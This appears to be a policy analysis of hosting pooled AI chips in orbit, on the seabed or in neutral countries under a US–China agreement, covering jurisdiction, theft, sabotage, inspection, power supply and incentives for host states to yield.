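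Forethought estimates what a launch costs SpaceX, while Google projects what customers will pay. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75 percent, and at that margin a launch costing $100 per kilogram would sell for $400. Orbit might then be cheaper than land for SpaceX but more expensive for everyone else, including the members of an agreement if they had to buy launches from SpaceX.

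Orbital chips would also be expensive to maintain, since no technician could replace a broken one. Forethought assumes that 9 percent fail each year, as in a large cluster on land, which leaves 62 percent working after five years. Natick's results suggest that sealed machines might last longer, but Natick's machines weren't exposed to radiation.

### Every satellite has a host

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming any part of space, but the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Each state must also authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. A Starmind satellite would be under American jurisdiction even while passing over Beijing, and American officials could order SpaceX to change how it used the chips.

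The rivals could ask a neutral country to register the satellites instead. Under a 1975 convention, a country that arranges a launch can register the satellite even if the rocket takes off from another country, as long as the other states involved agree. Switzerland could pay for a launch from Florida and put the satellite on its own register. An international organization can do this too, as the European Space Agency has. But a great power could threaten Switzerland with tariffs, and the Swiss would need foreign rockets to replace the satellites about every five years.

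The limited choice of rockets favors the United States. Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only one likely to launch cheaply enough in the near term, and doesn't expect China's nearest equivalent, the Long March 9, to fly before 2030. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, so unless China waited for its own rocket, it would have to hand its chips to an American competitor and trust that they reached orbit unaltered.

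### On the seabed, control depends on distance from shore

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides authority over undersea installations roughly as follows:

- Within 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) of the coast, the coastal state is sovereign over the water and the seabed. Natick and the Shanghai data center are both in this zone.
- Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has the exclusive right to authorize and regulate installations built for economic purposes. It keeps this right further out if its continental shelf extends further.
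- Beyond that, any country may build, and none may claim the seabed.

China has joined the convention. The United States hasn't, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law.

Only the outermost zone has no host country, and the sea there is usually several kilometers deep. At 4,000 meters the pressure is about 400 times atmospheric pressure, while Natick's cylinder stood in water shallow enough for divers to reach. A gigawatt site that far out would also need its own power station or a very long cable, and the country supplying power through the cable could shut the site down.

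### Capturing chips without touching them

A space shuttle crew captured two satellites and brought them home in 1984, and a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead navigation satellite into another orbit in 2022. But a gigawatt of chips would need about 20,000 satellites if each had the 50-kilowatt solar array of a Starlink V3, which is too many for anyone to collect this way.

An army could gain use of the same chips by occupying the control center, if it also obtained the passwords. In one respect it would be better off than Russia is at Zaporizhzhia. The satellites would have their own power and cooling, so the host could not stop a forbidden training run by cutting off the electricity.

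Hackers might not need physical access. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe. They didn't take over the satellite, but Forethought considers ground stations the weakest part of an orbital data center's security. Operators need many stations, or relays through other satellites, because a satellite in low orbit passes over any one station in minutes. Each station also has a host country, and NSDPI notes that China has been building tracking and command stations in Africa and South America.

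The rivals could make a captured control center much less useful by requiring digital signatures from both of them before the satellites would run a new program. The same lock would work on land, but a thief there could take the chips apart and spend months defeating it. In orbit, the thief would have to find a flaw in the software or have planted one before launch. This is the best security argument for putting pooled chips in space, though it depends on locks that engineers haven't finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such mechanisms feasible in principle but says some are more mature than others.

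Chips on the seabed are easier to steal than chips in orbit. A crane barge can raise a unit like Natick's in about a day, and a navy could disguise the operation as a repair. But the thief would have to disconnect the power and set the machines up again elsewhere. Taking over the shore station would be quicker, since the chips could keep running in place.

### Destruction is easier than theft

Forethought concludes that orbital data centers would be harder to steal from than data centers on land but easier to destroy. Shooting down satellites one at a time would still be expensive, because each anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million per missile, destroying 20,000 satellites would cost $400 billion, about 13 times the value of the chips.

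An attacker could disable data centers in orbit more cheaply by filling the orbit with debris or exploding a nuclear weapon there. In 1962, an American nuclear test in space disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Either method would also damage other countries' satellites and the attacker's own, which should discourage a country that depends on its satellites much more than a country that has few.

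Google's tight clusters, the best layout for training, would be especially fragile because fragments from one broken satellite could hit its neighbors. That fragility might be an advantage for mutually assured compute destruction, since the satellites, unlike the sites in Mongolia and Canada, have nobody living beside them. But debris in the higher orbits could remain dangerous for decades after the dispute ended.

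Jamming does less damage, and governments already use it. During the 2026 war Iran jammed Starlink so heavily that more than 80 percent of its data packets were lost. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored the service. Jamming would keep customers from using orbital chips, but it might not stop a training run already under way unless the chips were designed to shut down when they stopped receiving regular codes.

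Saboteurs can cut the cables to a seabed data center and may never be identified, as the damage to the Svalbard cable showed. After saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic in September 2022, police took almost three years to arrest a suspect. A rival whose undersea chips went offline might have to decide whether to retaliate long before it knew who was responsible.

### Inspecting chips that nobody can reach

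The monitoring that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. If other checks leave doubts, somebody can cut the power to the whole building from a single point. Power to an undersea data center could also be cut this way, because its electricity comes through a cable, and a meter on shore would show how hard the machines were working. Inspectors could have a unit raised, but each inspection would break the seal that seems to have made Natick reliable.

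In orbit, inspectors would lose both safeguards, because each satellite has its own power supply and no inspector can visit. With 72 chips aboard, each Starmind satellite would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for all of them.

Inspectors could do much of their work before launch by counting the chips, checking the locks, installing their own sensors and staying with the satellite until the rocket left. After launch, radar and telescopes could track the satellite, and nobody could secretly take the chips back to a laboratory. Inspectors might also use infrared telescopes to estimate how much power the satellite was using, because all its electricity ends up as heat.

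To find undeclared chips, however, inspectors would have to look inside every satellite, including military ones, since a communications satellite could hide a few AI chips. In 1988, the Soviet Union proposed inspecting all payloads before launch to keep weapons out of space, but other governments didn't agree.

Inspection before launch would also reveal little about what the chips did later, because operators can send up new software at any time. Forethought suggests launching the satellites without an AI model and uploading one over an encrypted link, to protect it from thieves on the ground. Inspectors could then examine only the hardware before launch.

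Chip failures would create another gap, because inspectors could not test whether chips reported as dead had really failed. If 9 percent of a million chips failed in a year, the operator would report 90,000 dead chips. Heat measurements might expose a large deception, but they probably wouldn't reveal a few chips on each satellite that were reported dead but still working.

Inspectors could ask for records of the chips' calculations and repeat a sample of them on identical machines on the ground. Radiation would cause some innocent mismatches, so inspectors would have to tolerate a few errors without allowing a cheater to pass off violations as radiation damage. They would also need to know that the records were complete, which requires trustworthy monitoring inside the chips. Once engineers have developed that monitoring, inspectors could use it equally well in a data center on land, which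 they could also inspect in person.

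## Candidate countries compared

Chips in orbit or on the seabed would still be under some government's authority, so the rivals would lose little by choosing a country with a power grid instead. Few countries outside the two camps have large grids, however. Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Canada, the UAE, Singapore, Paraguay, Uruguay and New Zealand are plausible candidates, but together they generate less than 5 percent of the world's electricity, and Canada accounts for almost half of that.

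### How much power the world's AI chips need

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. Their computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026. If the remaining chips need as much power for the same computing, the world total is

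20.4 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 44 GW.

Epoch is 90 percent confident that its coverage is between 30 and 79 percent, so the total could be from 26 to 68 gigawatts.

Chip sales provide a separate check. AI chips in data centers drew about 11.8 gigawatts in late 2025, according to a Stanford report that Business Today (2026) summarizes. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which gives about 30 gigawatts. The multiplier is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts it at roughly 2, which would give about 24 gigawatts.

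The stock has grown a great deal since then. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold each year, but 44 gigawatts is only about 1.5 times 30. Newer chips do more computing per watt, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference, so 44 gigawatts may be somewhat low.

The 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would need only about 20 gigawatts under the usual rule of a million per gigawatt. That rule suits the newest chips, though even they fall a little short of it once cooling is included. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of computers. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling at such sites, that is about 850,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

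Epoch estimates that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, so 44 gigawatts of data centers would draw 26 to 35 gigawatts. *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (James, 2026) reports a consistent forecast from the research firm Gartner, which expects all data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of about 64 gigawatts, and AI servers to use more than conventional ones by 2027. A host country would still need to be able to supply the full 44 gigawatts, because a large training run can keep every chip busy for weeks.

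### What each country could power

A country's average output is its yearly generation divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. The figures below are rounded and come from 2024 or 2025. The third column compares this output with the 4.4 gigawatts that a tenth of the world's AI chips would need.

| Country | Average generation (GW) | A tenth of the chips, as a share of generation | What it could host |
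|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 74 | 6% | A tenth |
| UAE | 19 | 23% | A tenth, with the plants it is planning |
| Norway | 18 | 24% | About 5%, or a tenth with new plants |
| Kazakhstan | 14 | 31% | A tenth, but only with new plants |
| Switzerland | 9 | 49% | 1 to 2% |
| Austria | 9 | 49% | 1 to 2% |
| Singapore | 7 | 63% | About 1% |
| Paraguay | 5 | 88% | About 5% while its surplus lasts |
| New Zealand | 5 | 88% | About 1% |
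| Iceland | 2.2 | 200% | About 1%, or 3% without its aluminum smelters |
| Uruguay | 1.7 | 260% | Less than 1% |
| Mongolia | 1 | 440% | Less than 1% |

None of these countries could host all the chips with the electricity it has now. Canada would have to divert 60 percent of its output, and Norway and the UAE would each need more than twice what they generate.

Norway and Paraguay do better than their size suggests because they export power. In a typical year Norway sells its neighbors about 2 gigawatts more than it buys. Paraguay uses only about half of its hydropower and sells most of the rest to Brazil, its partner in the Itaipu dam. But Paraguay's own demand is growing quickly and could use up the surplus in the 2030s. Droughts also reduce hydropower in both countries.

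Iceland could free up power by closing its aluminum smelters, which use roughly three-fifths of its electricity, or about 1.3 gigawatts. But it would be replacing an industry that can sell metal to anyone with one that depends on the good will of two great powers.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A host with 4.4 gigawatts to spare could therefore take roughly all of China's chips but only about a seventh of America's. If both countries sent half their chips, the host would need about 18 gigawatts, as much as Norway generates.

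### How the answer changes as the stock grows

The International Energy Agency expects AI data centers' power demand to double by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). A tenth of the world's AI chips would then need about 9 gigawatts, as much electricity as Switzerland or Austria generates in total.

Demand could easily grow faster than that. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Four more years at that rate would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by 39 (2.5⁴). For power demand to no more than double, chips would have to become vastly more efficient or sales growth would have to slow sharply.

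After Plan A's hundredfold build-up between 2030 and 2033, the chips would need about 900 gigawatts, a quarter of the world's present electricity, even if they did ten times as much computing per watt by then. All of Canada's electricity would run only 8 percent of them. A country that could host a meaningful share of the chips in 2030 could host only a token share by 2033, unless it built power stations as fast as the rivals built chips.

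If an agreement stopped chip production, a tenth of the stock would still need about 4.4 gigawatts of power, and less as old chips failed. Small hosts are therefore much more practical if production halts than if the stock keeps growing.

### Why cheap electricity matters less than it seems

Paraguay and Iceland have cheap hydropower, but this would save the chips' owners little. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), World Bank economist Michael Lokshin compares 85 countries as possible exporters of AI computing and finds that their production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent. Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost of each unit of computing, and chips cost much the same everywhere.

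Lokshin starts from a standard theory of trade, in which each country exports what it can produce relatively cheaply, and adds a limit on each country's capacity. The cost of producing computing depends on electricity, hardware and the building. Lokshin then adds the cost of delivering it to a particular buyer. Slow network connections make the computing less valuable, and distrust between the buyer's country and the seller's acts like a surcharge.

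Suppose that a host produces computing 15 percent more cheaply than a buyer could at home, but distrust adds 20 percent. The buyer would pay

0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02,

or 2 percent more than at home. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in rich countries removes nearly all the export potential of cheap developing countries. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest costs of all, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data centers. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract much more investment with middling costs.

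A local operator's cost of capital also matters. If it is 10 percentage points above a large American company's, each hour of a chip's use costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries. An agreement could avoid this cost by having the rivals pay for the site directly.

Lokshin concludes that a lack of institutional credibility, not the price of power, holds most countries back. Credibility here includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and political alignment with the buyers. This supports choosing a country with strong courts and a long record of keeping contracts. But political alignment helps only a host whose customers are all on one side. The more closely a country is aligned with American buyers, the less China is likely to trust it with chips, so a ranking of commercial hosts can be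 a misleading guide to neutral ones.

### Why delay costs so much

The main commercial obstacle is how long it takes to get chips running. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment. Of the twelve candidates, they included only Canada and the UAE.

Their model adds up a data center's income after costs and taxes over 12 years, plus an estimate of what it would be worth at the end. Money received later counts for less, by about 6 percent a year. In simplified form, the value is

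V = Σ CFₜ ÷ 1.06ᵗ + TV ÷ 1.06¹²,

where CFₜ is the cash flow in year t and TV is the final value, set at eight times average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The model assumes that owners replace their chips every four years, use them 70 percent of the time, and earn the same revenue in every country. It averages two cases, one in which the site runs on its own small gas generators until it gets a grid connection and one in which it waits for the grid.

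On these assumptions, a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million (5.5 percent of its value), more than the $441 million cost of a doubling in its electricity price. The typical wait from approval to first operation is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranks first, followed by the United States.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6 percent, moving every payment back a year reduces the total by 5.7 percent, almost exactly the model's result. A government planning for decades might use 3 percent, which would reduce the loss to about 2.9 percent. The delay might then no longer matter more than a doubling of power prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also have only moderate to low confidence in their estimates of building times outside the United States.

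The baseline also leaves out the war with Iran. In the scenario for a long conflict, which adds a year's delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. Its speed comes partly from officials who can order state-owned utilities to serve data centers first, but who could also order them to stop service.

Delay also makes an agreement between rivals riskier, because the chips would stay at home until the host country was ready. Even the UAE needs more than five times the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline to start a single 100-megawatt site. The chips would therefore have to be monitored inside the United States and China before any transfer to a third country, and either government could back out during those years.

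### Stability, alliances, arms and trade

The next table groups recent scores from the World Bank's political stability index into broad bands. The index rates how likely unrest and political violence seem to be. The military spending figures are estimates for 2024 from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The trade column gives the approximate shares of goods exports that went to the United States and China. The last column compares only routes, because all 12 countries depend on foreign chipmakers.

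| Country | Political stability | Military ties | Military spending (share of GDP) | Exports to US / China | Routes for parts and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | High | NATO | 1–2% | Over 70% / under 5% | Own coasts; most land links cross the US |
| UAE | High before the 2026 war | Hosts US troops | No recent figure | Under 5% / 5–15% | Strait of Hormuz and Red Sea |
| Norway | High | NATO | 2–3% | Under 5% / under 5% | Open coast; many cables |
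| Kazakhstan | Middling | Russian-led alliance | Under 1% | Under 5% / 15–30% | Mostly through Russia or China |
| Switzerland | Very high | Neutral | Under 1% | 15–30% / 5–15% | Through European neighbors |
| Austria | High | Neutral; EU member | About 1% | 5–15% / under 5% | Through European neighbors |
| Singapore | Very high | None; US forces have access | 2–3% | 5–15% / 5–15% | Major port and cable hub |
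| Paraguay | Middling | Rio Treaty | Under 1% | Under 5% / under 5% | Through Brazil and Argentina |
| New Zealand | Very high | Close US partner | 1–2% | 5–15% / 15–30% | Open coast; a few long cables |
| Iceland | Very high | NATO | No army | 5–15% / under 5% | Open coast; a few cables |
| Uruguay | Very high | Rio Treaty | About 2% | 5–15% / 15–30% | Open coast; a few cables |
| Mongolia | High | None | Under 1% | Under 5% / about 90% | Only through Russia or China |

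Several of these scores need explaining.

**Mongolia** rates well for stability because the index mainly measures domestic problems. It is a poor guide to whether a neighbor could pressure the government by closing the border. The UAE's good scores have the same limitation, as they predate Iran's attack on the country.

**Paraguay and Uruguay** are less neutral than they look, because both belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947, which includes the United States and treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Uruguay began to leave in 2019 but reversed the decision the next year. Few people expect the treaty to govern a real war, so it probably matters less than NATO membership. Paraguay's more serious problem is that it recognizes Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing, which is also why it sells so little to China directly. It would almost certainly have to change that policy before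 China sent it any chips.

**New Zealand** has had no American defense guarantee since 1986, when the United States suspended its commitments because New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. It still shares intelligence with the United States and has a separate alliance with Australia. China buys about a quarter of its exports, so the United States and China both have some influence over New Zealand, but neither is dominant.

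**Singapore** comes closest to equal trade with the two rivals. It has no mutual defense treaty with the United States but has let American ships and aircraft use its bases since 1990. Most of its electricity comes from imported natural gas. Its armed forces are well equipped, but the country is so small that they would have little room to retreat.

**Switzerland** spends a small share of its income on defense, but military service and mountains make it harder to occupy than you would expect from its spending. It buys American fighter jets. Every road and cable into the country crosses the territory of neighbors that would probably be friendlier to Washington than to Beijing in a crisis.

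**Uruguay** has a weaker military than its defense budget suggests, partly because the budget includes pensions. Its distance from both rivals probably protects it more than its army does.

**The UAE** has well-equipped forces, but SIPRI has published no estimate of its military spending for about a decade, so we leave the score blank rather than guess.

### Enough power usually means a patron

Of the twelve candidates, only Canada, the UAE, Norway and Kazakhstan could run a tenth of the world's AI chips on less than a third of their present electricity. All four have military ties to the United States or Russia. The other eight, which include most of the countries with weaker military ties, would each need about half of their electricity or more.

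This pattern partly reflects which countries are on the list. Brazil generates about 86 gigawatts on average, more than Canada, and could host a tenth of the chips using 5 percent of its electricity. It has no American bases and sells far more to China than to the United States. India generates almost three times as much electricity as Brazil. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* mentions announced sites of a gigawatt or more in both countries.

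Large unaligned countries such as India and Brazil are therefore the main exception to the trade-off. They could resist pressure better than Uruguay or Mongolia, but they have their own AI ambitions and would have more use for the chips, so they would act as partners rather than just custodians. India also has a disputed border with China, and Brazil belongs to both the Rio Treaty and BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia.

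Paraguay is a small exception, at least on power. Its surplus electricity could run about 5 percent of the world's AI chips without new dams, though Brazil would lose power it now buys and would want a say in the decision.

The rivals could also divide the chips among several small hosts. If Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Paraguay, New Zealand, Uruguay and Mongolia each gave up a tenth of its electricity, together they could supply about 3.7 gigawatts, enough to power 8 percent of the world's AI chips. Dividing the chips would make any one seizure less valuable, but the rivals would have to negotiate with seven governments. More than 90 percent of the chips would still be elsewhere, so the arrangement would do little to deter either rival from leaving.

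### Building power stations for the chips

A host doesn't have to rely on the power it has now. Epoch's estimates imply a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete AI data center, so enough sites for a tenth of the world's chips would cost about $132 billion. A modern gas power plant costs perhaps $2.5 billion per gigawatt. With a fifth more capacity than the data centers need, in case of breakdowns, the plants would cost

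4.4 × 1.2 × $2.5 billion ≈ $13 billion,

before fuel. That adds about 10 percent to the bill, which the rivals could afford.

Delay is again the larger problem. If the Carnegie estimate scales proportionally, each year of delay would cost owners about $24 billion, nearly twice the price of the plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large gas turbines, and one of the biggest manufacturers is sold out through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average in North America, and up to five. Smaller generators arrive sooner and work well for a few hundred megawatts, but it is difficult to supply several gigawatts with them.

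Relying on gas would also create a new weakness in countries that import it. Switzerland and Austria would need more gas from pipelines that cross their neighbors, and Uruguay would need more pipeline gas from Argentina or deliveries by sea.

Solar panels avoid this dependence once they are in place. Data centers with a capacity of 4.4 gigawatts would use about 3 gigawatts on average. To supply that, a sunny country would need some 15 gigawatts of panels on roughly 300 square kilometers, plus enough batteries for the nights. Uruguay has the land, but with 3.5 million people it would probably need years to install the panels, since 15 gigawatts is more than a third of the solar capacity the whole United States added in 2024. It would also need other power for long cloudy periods.

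Nuclear plants take even longer to build. The UAE started building its Barakah plant in 2012 and completed its fourth reactor in 2024. Kazakhstan has chosen Russia's Rosatom to build its first large nuclear plant, which should start up in the mid-2030s, and Chinese companies want to build the next. Kazakhstan might then have enough electricity for a large share of the chips, but it would depend on a Russian company for some of that power.

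New power stations would still be useful to the host's people if the agreement collapsed and the chips left. Uruguay would keep the solar panels and Kazakhstan the reactors. The rivals could offer the power stations as part of the payment and build them before any chips arrived, so that a small country wouldn't have to pay for power it couldn't use once the chips left.

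## What made hosts hold or yield

A country with enough electricity for the pooled chips might still hand them to a patron. Earlier hosts faced very different demands, from a route for an army to a share of an AI boom, but their choices offer some guidance. The table shows what each host held as a share of its economy. Most of the shares are rough estimates, but they are accurate enough to distinguish a tenth from a thousandth.

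| Host and what it held | Value next to the host's economy | Main lever | Did rival powers balance each other? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914: a route into France | No price | Ultimatum, then invasion | Britain fought Germany, but too late | Refused; four years of occupation |
| Sweden, 1940–43: iron ore and railways | A few percent | Fear of invasion; trade | Not until Germany was losing | Sold ore and let troops through |
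| Bank of England and BIS, 1939: Czechoslovak gold | About 0.1% of Britain's | Order signed under occupation | No | Gave up half within days |
| France, 1940: Belgian gold | About 2% | Prisoners and occupation costs | No | Handed it over |
| Belgium, since 2022: Russian reserves | Nearly a third | Pressure from EU partners and Russia | Partly | Kept them frozen |
| Netherlands, 2025: Nexperia | Well under 1% | American export rules, Chinese export ban | No | Took control from the owner, then partly retreated |
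| Kyrgyzstan, 2009–14: Manas air base | Rent of 0.4%, later about 1% | Rent, loans, fuel duties | Yes, until the US lost interest | Kept it, then closed it |
| Djibouti: several foreign bases | About a tenth | Rent and loans | Yes | Kept all the main tenants |
| Denmark, 2025–26: Greenland | No rent | Threats of tariffs and force | European allies helped Denmark | Gave more access, kept sovereignty |
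| Ukraine, 2022: Zaporizhzhia plant | A fifth of its electricity | Invasion | Not in time | Lost it |
| UAE, 2025–26: American AI chips | 5–6% for the first gigawatt | Chip licenses; Iranian attacks | No | Cut its Chinese ties and kept building |
| Kazakhstan, since 2019: reactor fuel | Under 0.1% | None so far | Yes | Kept it, without a real test |
| Norway: seeds in Svalbard | Tiny | None so far | No need | Returned seeds on request |

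The size of the asset relative to the host's economy is a poor predictor of whether the host held or yielded. Germany got gold worth about a thousandth of Britain's yearly output in three days, while Belgium has held on to reserves worth nearly a third of its own yearly output for more than four years. Pooled chips would be at the top of this range or beyond it. Ten million AI chips at $30,000 each would be worth $300 billion, about three-fifths of Norway's yearly output and nearly four times Uruguay's.

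It mattered more whether anyone would help the host refuse. Sweden and Vichy France faced Germany largely alone, and both yielded. Denmark had European allies, and Belgium's EU partners were reluctant to overrule it. Interest from two great powers in the same asset can protect a host, but doesn't always. In Djibouti each power can have its own base, so they all benefit if the government stays in place. At Manas, Russia wanted the Americans out, and the two bid against each other. Pooled chips would be more like Manas, because either rival would gain by taking the other's share.

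Hosts also gave up other people's property more easily when somebody else bore the loss. Belgium resisted giving up the Russian reserves largely because it expected to pay the damages itself.

Thirteen cases, most of them famous, can't show how often hosts yield. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites broader figures for foreign companies. Between 1960 and 1976, at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries had to give up ownership. They represented 4.4 percent of the value of foreign-owned firms in those countries. Thomas and Worrall knew of no major expropriations between 1978 and the time they wrote. They think many of the earlier ones followed from economic calculation more than ideology, so the calculation is worth writing down.

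### A condition for a hand-over

A host that cares only about its national income hands over the chips if

b + s > R/r + pL,

where

- b is what the patron pays for the chips,
- s is the harm the host expects to avoid by giving in to the patron's threats,
- R is the yearly rent for hosting, which ends with a hand-over,
- r is the host's yearly discount rate, so R/r is the present value of rent that would otherwise continue forever,
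- p is the chance that somebody punishes the host, and
- L is what the punishment would cost it.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the rivals pay $5 billion a year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the host sees a 50 percent chance of a $40 billion punishment. The threshold is

$5 billion ÷ 0.10 + 0.5 × $40 billion = $70 billion.

The chips would cost $300 billion to buy, so a patron could pay the host $100 billion and still save $200 billion. Threats would reduce the payment needed to a little over $20 billion if the host expected to avoid $50 billion of harm by giving in. To raise the host's threshold for yielding to $300 billion through rent alone, the rivals would have to pay $28 billion a year.

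Even $300 billion may be too low. The Carnegie Endowment's estimates imply that a 100-megawatt American data center is worth up to about $10 billion over its life. At that rate, the ten gigawatts needed for ten million chips would be worth about $1 trillion. That figure includes later generations of chips, which a captor might not get, but it leaves out any military advantage.

The 2009 dispute over the Manas air base provides a rough test. At a 10 percent discount rate, the old rent of $17.4 million a year was worth $174 million. Russia offered a $2 billion loan and about $330 million in aid and debt relief, for which it wanted some property in return. The condition therefore predicts that Kyrgyzstan would close the base, and it announced that it would. After Russia had paid part of its offer, the United States raised the rent to $60 million a year, worth $600 million at the same discount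 rate, which made keeping the base open the better deal.

The case fits the model less well if R includes everything the base brought in. The Congressional Research Service cites an Air Force figure of more than $64 million for the 2008 fiscal year, most of which was not base rent. With that figure as R, whether Russia's first offer was high enough depends on how much of the loan was really a gift. President Bakiyev also seems to have underestimated pL, since Russian fuel duties helped force him from office the year after the offer.

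### When the host expects the agreement to end

Rent is a weaker restraint if the host doesn't expect to receive it for long. With T years left, the remaining rent is worth

R × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) ÷ r.

| Years of rent left | Value of the rent | Threshold with the same punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| 10 | $31 billion | $51 billion |
| 5 | $19 billion | $39 billion |
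| 1 | $5 billion | $25 billion |

The expected punishment would probably shrink too, because rivals abandoning the agreement might not enforce it. If the chance of punishment fell to 10 percent with one year left, the threshold would be less than $9 billion, about 3 percent of the chips' price.

Suppose the host didn't know the date but saw a 6 percent chance each year that the agreement would collapse and the rent would stop. It would value the rent at about $29 billion, so the threshold would be about $49 billion from the first day. Past agreements give a host little basis for confidence. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

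A fixed end date is worse still because, as Thomas and Worrall point out, a host has no reason to behave well in a known final period, and an investor who foresees this won't invest. The rivals would need to take their chips home before the last payment was due.

### Leaders may be cheaper than states

The condition treats the host as one decision-maker with one budget, but a ruler may care much more about a private share of the money than about the state's income. Type Investigations (2010) reported that an American fuel contractor at Manas paid about $120 million between 2002 and 2005 to two firms run by President Akayev's son and son-in-law. The state's rent for four years came to about $8 million. The $120 million paid for work on a fuel contract, so only part of it can have been profit, and it wasn't necessarily a bribe.

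The suspicion itself did damage. *Mystery at Manas* (2010), a report by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, found no credible evidence of financial links between the contractors and Bakiyev, Akayev's successor. Much of Kyrgyzstan's political elite nevertheless believed that the United States had bribed both presidents.

*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) offers a way to estimate a leader's share. It compares World Bank payments to 22 very aid-dependent countries with those countries' bank deposits abroad. Deposits in secretive financial centers such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose in the same quarter as the payments, while deposits elsewhere did not. The increase equaled about 7.5 percent of the aid, and about 15 percent in the seven most dependent countries. In a wider group of 46 countries it was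 about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The data don't show who owned the accounts, and they leave out money that went into property or shell companies.

Suppose a ruler took 7.5 percent of the $5 billion annual rent, or $375 million a year. If the ruler expected three more years in power, that income would be worth about $0.9 billion. A patron might then bribe the ruler for a few billion dollars, mostly to cover the risk of prison or exile, while buying off the whole country would take $70 billion. The ruler would still need guards, officials and engineers to cooperate. The danger of such a bribe is much greater in a poor autocracy than in Norway or Switzerland.

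### Fear, voters and principle

Fear can outweigh any payment, as it probably did when Sweden let German troops through. Putting a dollar value on s makes little sense for a government that expects to lose its country. A patron also pays nothing for a threat that works. The condition didn't apply at Zaporizhzhia, because Russia never asked for Ukraine's consent.

Voters can make a host refuse a profitable deal, as when the Philippine Senate narrowly rejected the American bases treaty. But voters may object to hosting the chips as much as to handing them over. Citizens who saw Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf might want the chips removed, and a patron could offer to take them.

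Some governments refuse to yield on principle or because their law requires it. Belgium in 1914 is the clearest example. Canada also kept to its extradition treaty in the Huawei case, although doing so served its main patron. A country with such a record is worth more to the rivals than one that merely demands a lot in return for yielding.

### What small states get for their votes

The United Nations Security Council offers evidence from outside these cases. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms, and a resolution needs nine votes. A poor country elected to the council can therefore have a vote that a great power wants, but only until a known date two years later.

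Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent when it joined the council. They measured the council's importance each year by how often the *New York Times* mentioned it. Aid rose by nearly 170 percent in the most important years and hardly changed in the least important. Aid fell back to near its earlier level soon after the country left, so it is unlikely that membership had merely drawn attention to the country's needs. The sums were small, an extra $16 million in a typical year and $45 million in an important one.

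That study couldn't show whether the money changed how members voted. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) came closer by collecting every vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. Members that always voted with the United States in a given year received 42 percent more American aid, and their loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were each 51 percent larger. Those that disagreed even once saw no clear increase. The data still can't rule out that some countries would have agreed without payment.

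Some Security Council members lost aid for refusing to vote with the United States. Yemen lost American aid after it declined to support the use of force against Iraq, according to Kuziemko and Werker. Dreher and colleagues note that Cuba opposed every resolution important to Washington in 1990 and 1991 and got nothing, but the United States hadn't been able to buy its vote.

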